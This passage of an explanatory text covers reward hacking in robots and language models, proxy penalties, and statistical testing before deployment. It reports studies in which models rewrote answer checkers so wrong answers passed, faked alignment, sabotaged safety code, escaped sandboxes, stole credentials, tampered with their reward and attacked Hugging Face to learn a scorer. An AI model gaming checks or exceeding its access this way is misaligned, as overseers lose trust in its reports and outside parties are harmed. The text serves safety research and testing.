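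Laidlaw and colleagues tested ORPO and a simpler penalty on the same five kinds of task as in the comparison with Max-Min. The simpler penalty applies only to changes in which action the policy chooses in a given state, while ORPO also penalises changes in which states the policy reaches. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, where higher is better.

| Task | Reference policy | Trained on proxy alone | Penalty on actions | Penalty on states and actions | Trained on true reward |
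|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic response | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.29 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Blood glucose control (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −74.8 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Language model training | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Same penalty | – |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.24 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Policies trained on the proxy alone did worse than the reference policy on every task. Penalising only actions didn't help on the pandemic or blood glucose tasks, because small changes in each action can add up. A gripper that moves 1 mm further left at every step is 10 cm off course after 100 steps, which may put it over the mug.

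The results are encouraging, but the team used the true reward to choose the strength of each penalty. On the pandemic task, even the better penalty achieved little of what training on the true reward did.

### Stronger learners

A proxy reward that works for a weak learner may fail for a stronger one. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, an early systematic study, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) trained policies on nine flawed proxies in four simulated environments, varying the size of the neural networks by a factor of between 100 and 10,000. In five of the nine cases, more capable policies earned less true reward, and in four of those the drop came suddenly at a certain size.

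One case was the traffic simulation mentioned earlier, which used average speed as a proxy for short journeys. Smaller networks let the cars they controlled merge onto a busy motorway, which slowed the traffic slightly. Larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. This raised the average speed because the cars already on the motorway kept moving, but the people in the stopped cars made no progress on their journeys.

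Other improvements had similar effects. When a traffic policy could control acceleration more finely, its proxy reward stayed about the same but its true reward fell. In the pandemic simulation, testing for infections more often also slightly lowered the true reward. A team that gave its robot a better camera or a more precise gripper could therefore make the outcome worse without seeing any change in the score.

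Four of the nine proxies caused no such decline, and in one video game the larger networks generally did better on both the proxy and the true reward. The two rewards were positively correlated in most of the cases where hacking occurred, so checking for a positive correlation would not have been enough to rule out hacking. Pan and colleagues tried to detect bad policies automatically by comparing their actions with those of a trusted policy, but every detector they reported performed close to random guessing on at least one task.

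More recent evidence from language models suggests that size is only part of the explanation. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave models arithmetic puzzles and the program that checked the answers. A model could solve the puzzle or rewrite the files so that a wrong answer passed. Training rewarded the model for passing the check, while a separate calculation it never saw recorded whether the answer was right.

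Only two of eight models learned to cheat when reinforcement learning was their only training on the puzzles. The researchers then trained the others to imitate 15,599 solutions from a stronger model, about 1.2% of which cheated, before reinforcement learning. Two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, then cheated more than 96% of the time in the final test. Two smaller models stayed below 20%, as did another model with 8 billion parameters. One of the smaller models later reached about 80% when cheating made up at least 5% of a smaller set of examples.

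Removing the cheating examples before training kept cheating near zero and led to the highest rate of correct answers, about 78%. Robotics teams that select demonstrations with an automated scorer also risk training on cheating examples that the scorer wrongly accepts.

In an assessment of cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic says that reducing reward hacking gets harder as its models advance, and that its pre-release checks didn't warn of misconduct this severe. This is a company's account of its own experience rather than a controlled comparison, but it agrees with Pan and colleagues' results for simpler learners.

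### When reward hacking spreads

Reward hacking on one kind of task can change a language model's behaviour on others. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported this in Claude models that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. According to a summary of the study by Khalifa and colleagues, the models then pretended to share their trainers' aims, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged code meant for safety work.

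In a later Anthropic study, *Training a misaligned reward seeker* (2026), Qi, Wright and colleagues trained a large Claude model on 80 environments that they knew it could exploit. In simulated tests, the trained model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other systems to get an answer key. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never launched an unauthorised attack.

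The later model appeared well behaved when it had no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research. Its misconduct was therefore narrower than in the 2025 study, though still severe. Ordinary tests of a model's conduct could miss this misconduct if they don't give the model a score to pursue.

Telling a model during training that an exploit is acceptable can limit its spread. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) add a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training instructions, such as asking for code that passes the tests by hard-coding the answers. After training, they remove the request and the model shows less of the behaviour, possibly because it has learned to cheat when asked rather than against people's wishes.

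*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) found that models given such instructions scored about the same on tests of misconduct as models that had never learned to hack. Training a model on documents that described reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour led it to profess that belief, even when challenged, but didn't prevent the wider misconduct.

The instructions also have drawbacks. In Khalifa and colleagues' experiment, training with the instructions nearly eliminated cheating once the researchers removed them, but correct answers fell early in training and only partly recovered. A penalty for tampering with the files preserved more of the model's ability to solve tasks without cheating. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns more generally that common remedies can hide this kind of misconduct until something in the context triggers it.

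All of these studies concern language models. The robot equivalent would be an arm that learned to open the wrong drawer and then began to handle the wrong objects in unrelated tasks. Testing for this would require a general robot model such as π0.7, because a policy that can only open drawers has no other tasks to affect. A team could train the model on the drawer reward and count wrong-object failures on tasks outside the training. It could then repeat the training with "either drawer will do" added to the policy's instruction but not the scorer's, and see whether the model makes fewer of these failures.

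METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that in July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment and attacked the company Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scorer worked. A policy that only moves a gripper can't operate a computer network, but the incident is relevant to robots directed by language models that can write code or go online. Developers of these robots need to test whether an agent can escape the sandbox, and should expect that a capable agent may try to discover a hidden scoring rule.

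### Releasing a robot in stages

Skalse and colleagues recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy before deployment. A team can do this in stages, giving the robot more freedom only after it passes a held-out measure at the current stage.

| Stage | What it adds | Held-out measure |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator | Thousands of cheap trials, including unusual tables | The simulator's record of which objects moved, if the reward doesn't use it |
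| Physical cell | Real weight, friction and contact | A hand count of what is in the bin |
| Supervised site | Objects and people that the team didn't choose | Hand counts, and every time the supervisor steps in |
| Wider use | Rare situations | Hand counts at random sites, and reports of missing belongings |

At the supervised site, the team has to count each intervention as a failure. Otherwise, a robot whose supervisor always rescued the mug in time would look safe to leave alone.

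Failures also have worse consequences in later stages. If the robot throws away a mug in the simulator, nothing is lost, but in the cell the team loses a real mug, and at a customer's site someone else does. The team should therefore try as hard as it can to find failures in the early stages, by putting mugs, keys and phones among the litter.

If the team retrains the policy after a failure, the earlier results apply only to the old policy. Testing of the new one should start again in the simulator, where trials are cheapest. Testing should also restart there when the team fits a better camera or a larger network, because Pan and colleagues found that behavior can change suddenly as an agent becomes more capable.

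### How many trials are enough?

Suppose the arm completes n trials in the cell without binning a mug. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of such a run is

(1 − p)ⁿ

At 95% confidence, the team can rule out any failure rate that would make this chance less than 5%. The highest rate it can't rule out satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

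When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. The table's last column assumes four minutes per trial, about the pace of each robot in the 96-robot fleet.

| Trials without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate (%) | Time for one robot (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 | 7 |
| 300 | 1 | 20 |
| 3,000 | 0.1 | 200 |
| 30,000 | 0.01 | 2,000 |

A fleet of 96 robots could complete 3,000 trials in just over two hours, if people could inspect that many bins.

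With one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and with two it rises to about 6.3/n. Supporting a claim that the failure rate is below 1% would then take about 470 or 630 trials instead of 300. Before testing starts, the team should choose how many trials to run and how many failures to accept. If it requires 300 perfect trials, even a good robot with a true failure rate of 0.1% would fail the test about a quarter of the time.

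Repeated testing is harder to correct for. A robot with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a failure. If the team retrained after each failed test without improving the robot, it would have about an even chance of passing by the 14th attempt. The team could then report 300 perfect trials, but would not be justified in claiming a failure rate below 1%.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. Suppose one table in 50 has a mug on it. In 300 ordinary trials, the arm would meet about six mugs. If it left all six alone, that result would still be consistent with a binning rate as high as 39%. (This figure comes from the exact formula, because 3/n is inaccurate for so few trials.) To support a rate below 1% for tables with mugs, the team would need 300 trials with a mug on the table.

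Even a low failure rate may be too high for wide use. If a thousand robots each cleared 100 tables a day, a failure rate of 0.1% would mean 100 mistakes daily. Supporting a claim that the rate is no higher than one in 100,000 would take 300,000 trials without a failure, which few teams could run before release. Inspections therefore have to continue after release, and the team needs a way to withdraw the policy quickly.

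Finally, the calculation assumes that inspectors notice every failure. If they notice only a fraction d of failures, the limit becomes 3/(d·n), so inspectors who miss half the binned mugs need twice as many trials to support the same limit. When mugs are hidden under litter, d is about zero for a rater who watches only the video, and no number of apparently perfect trials would support any limit.
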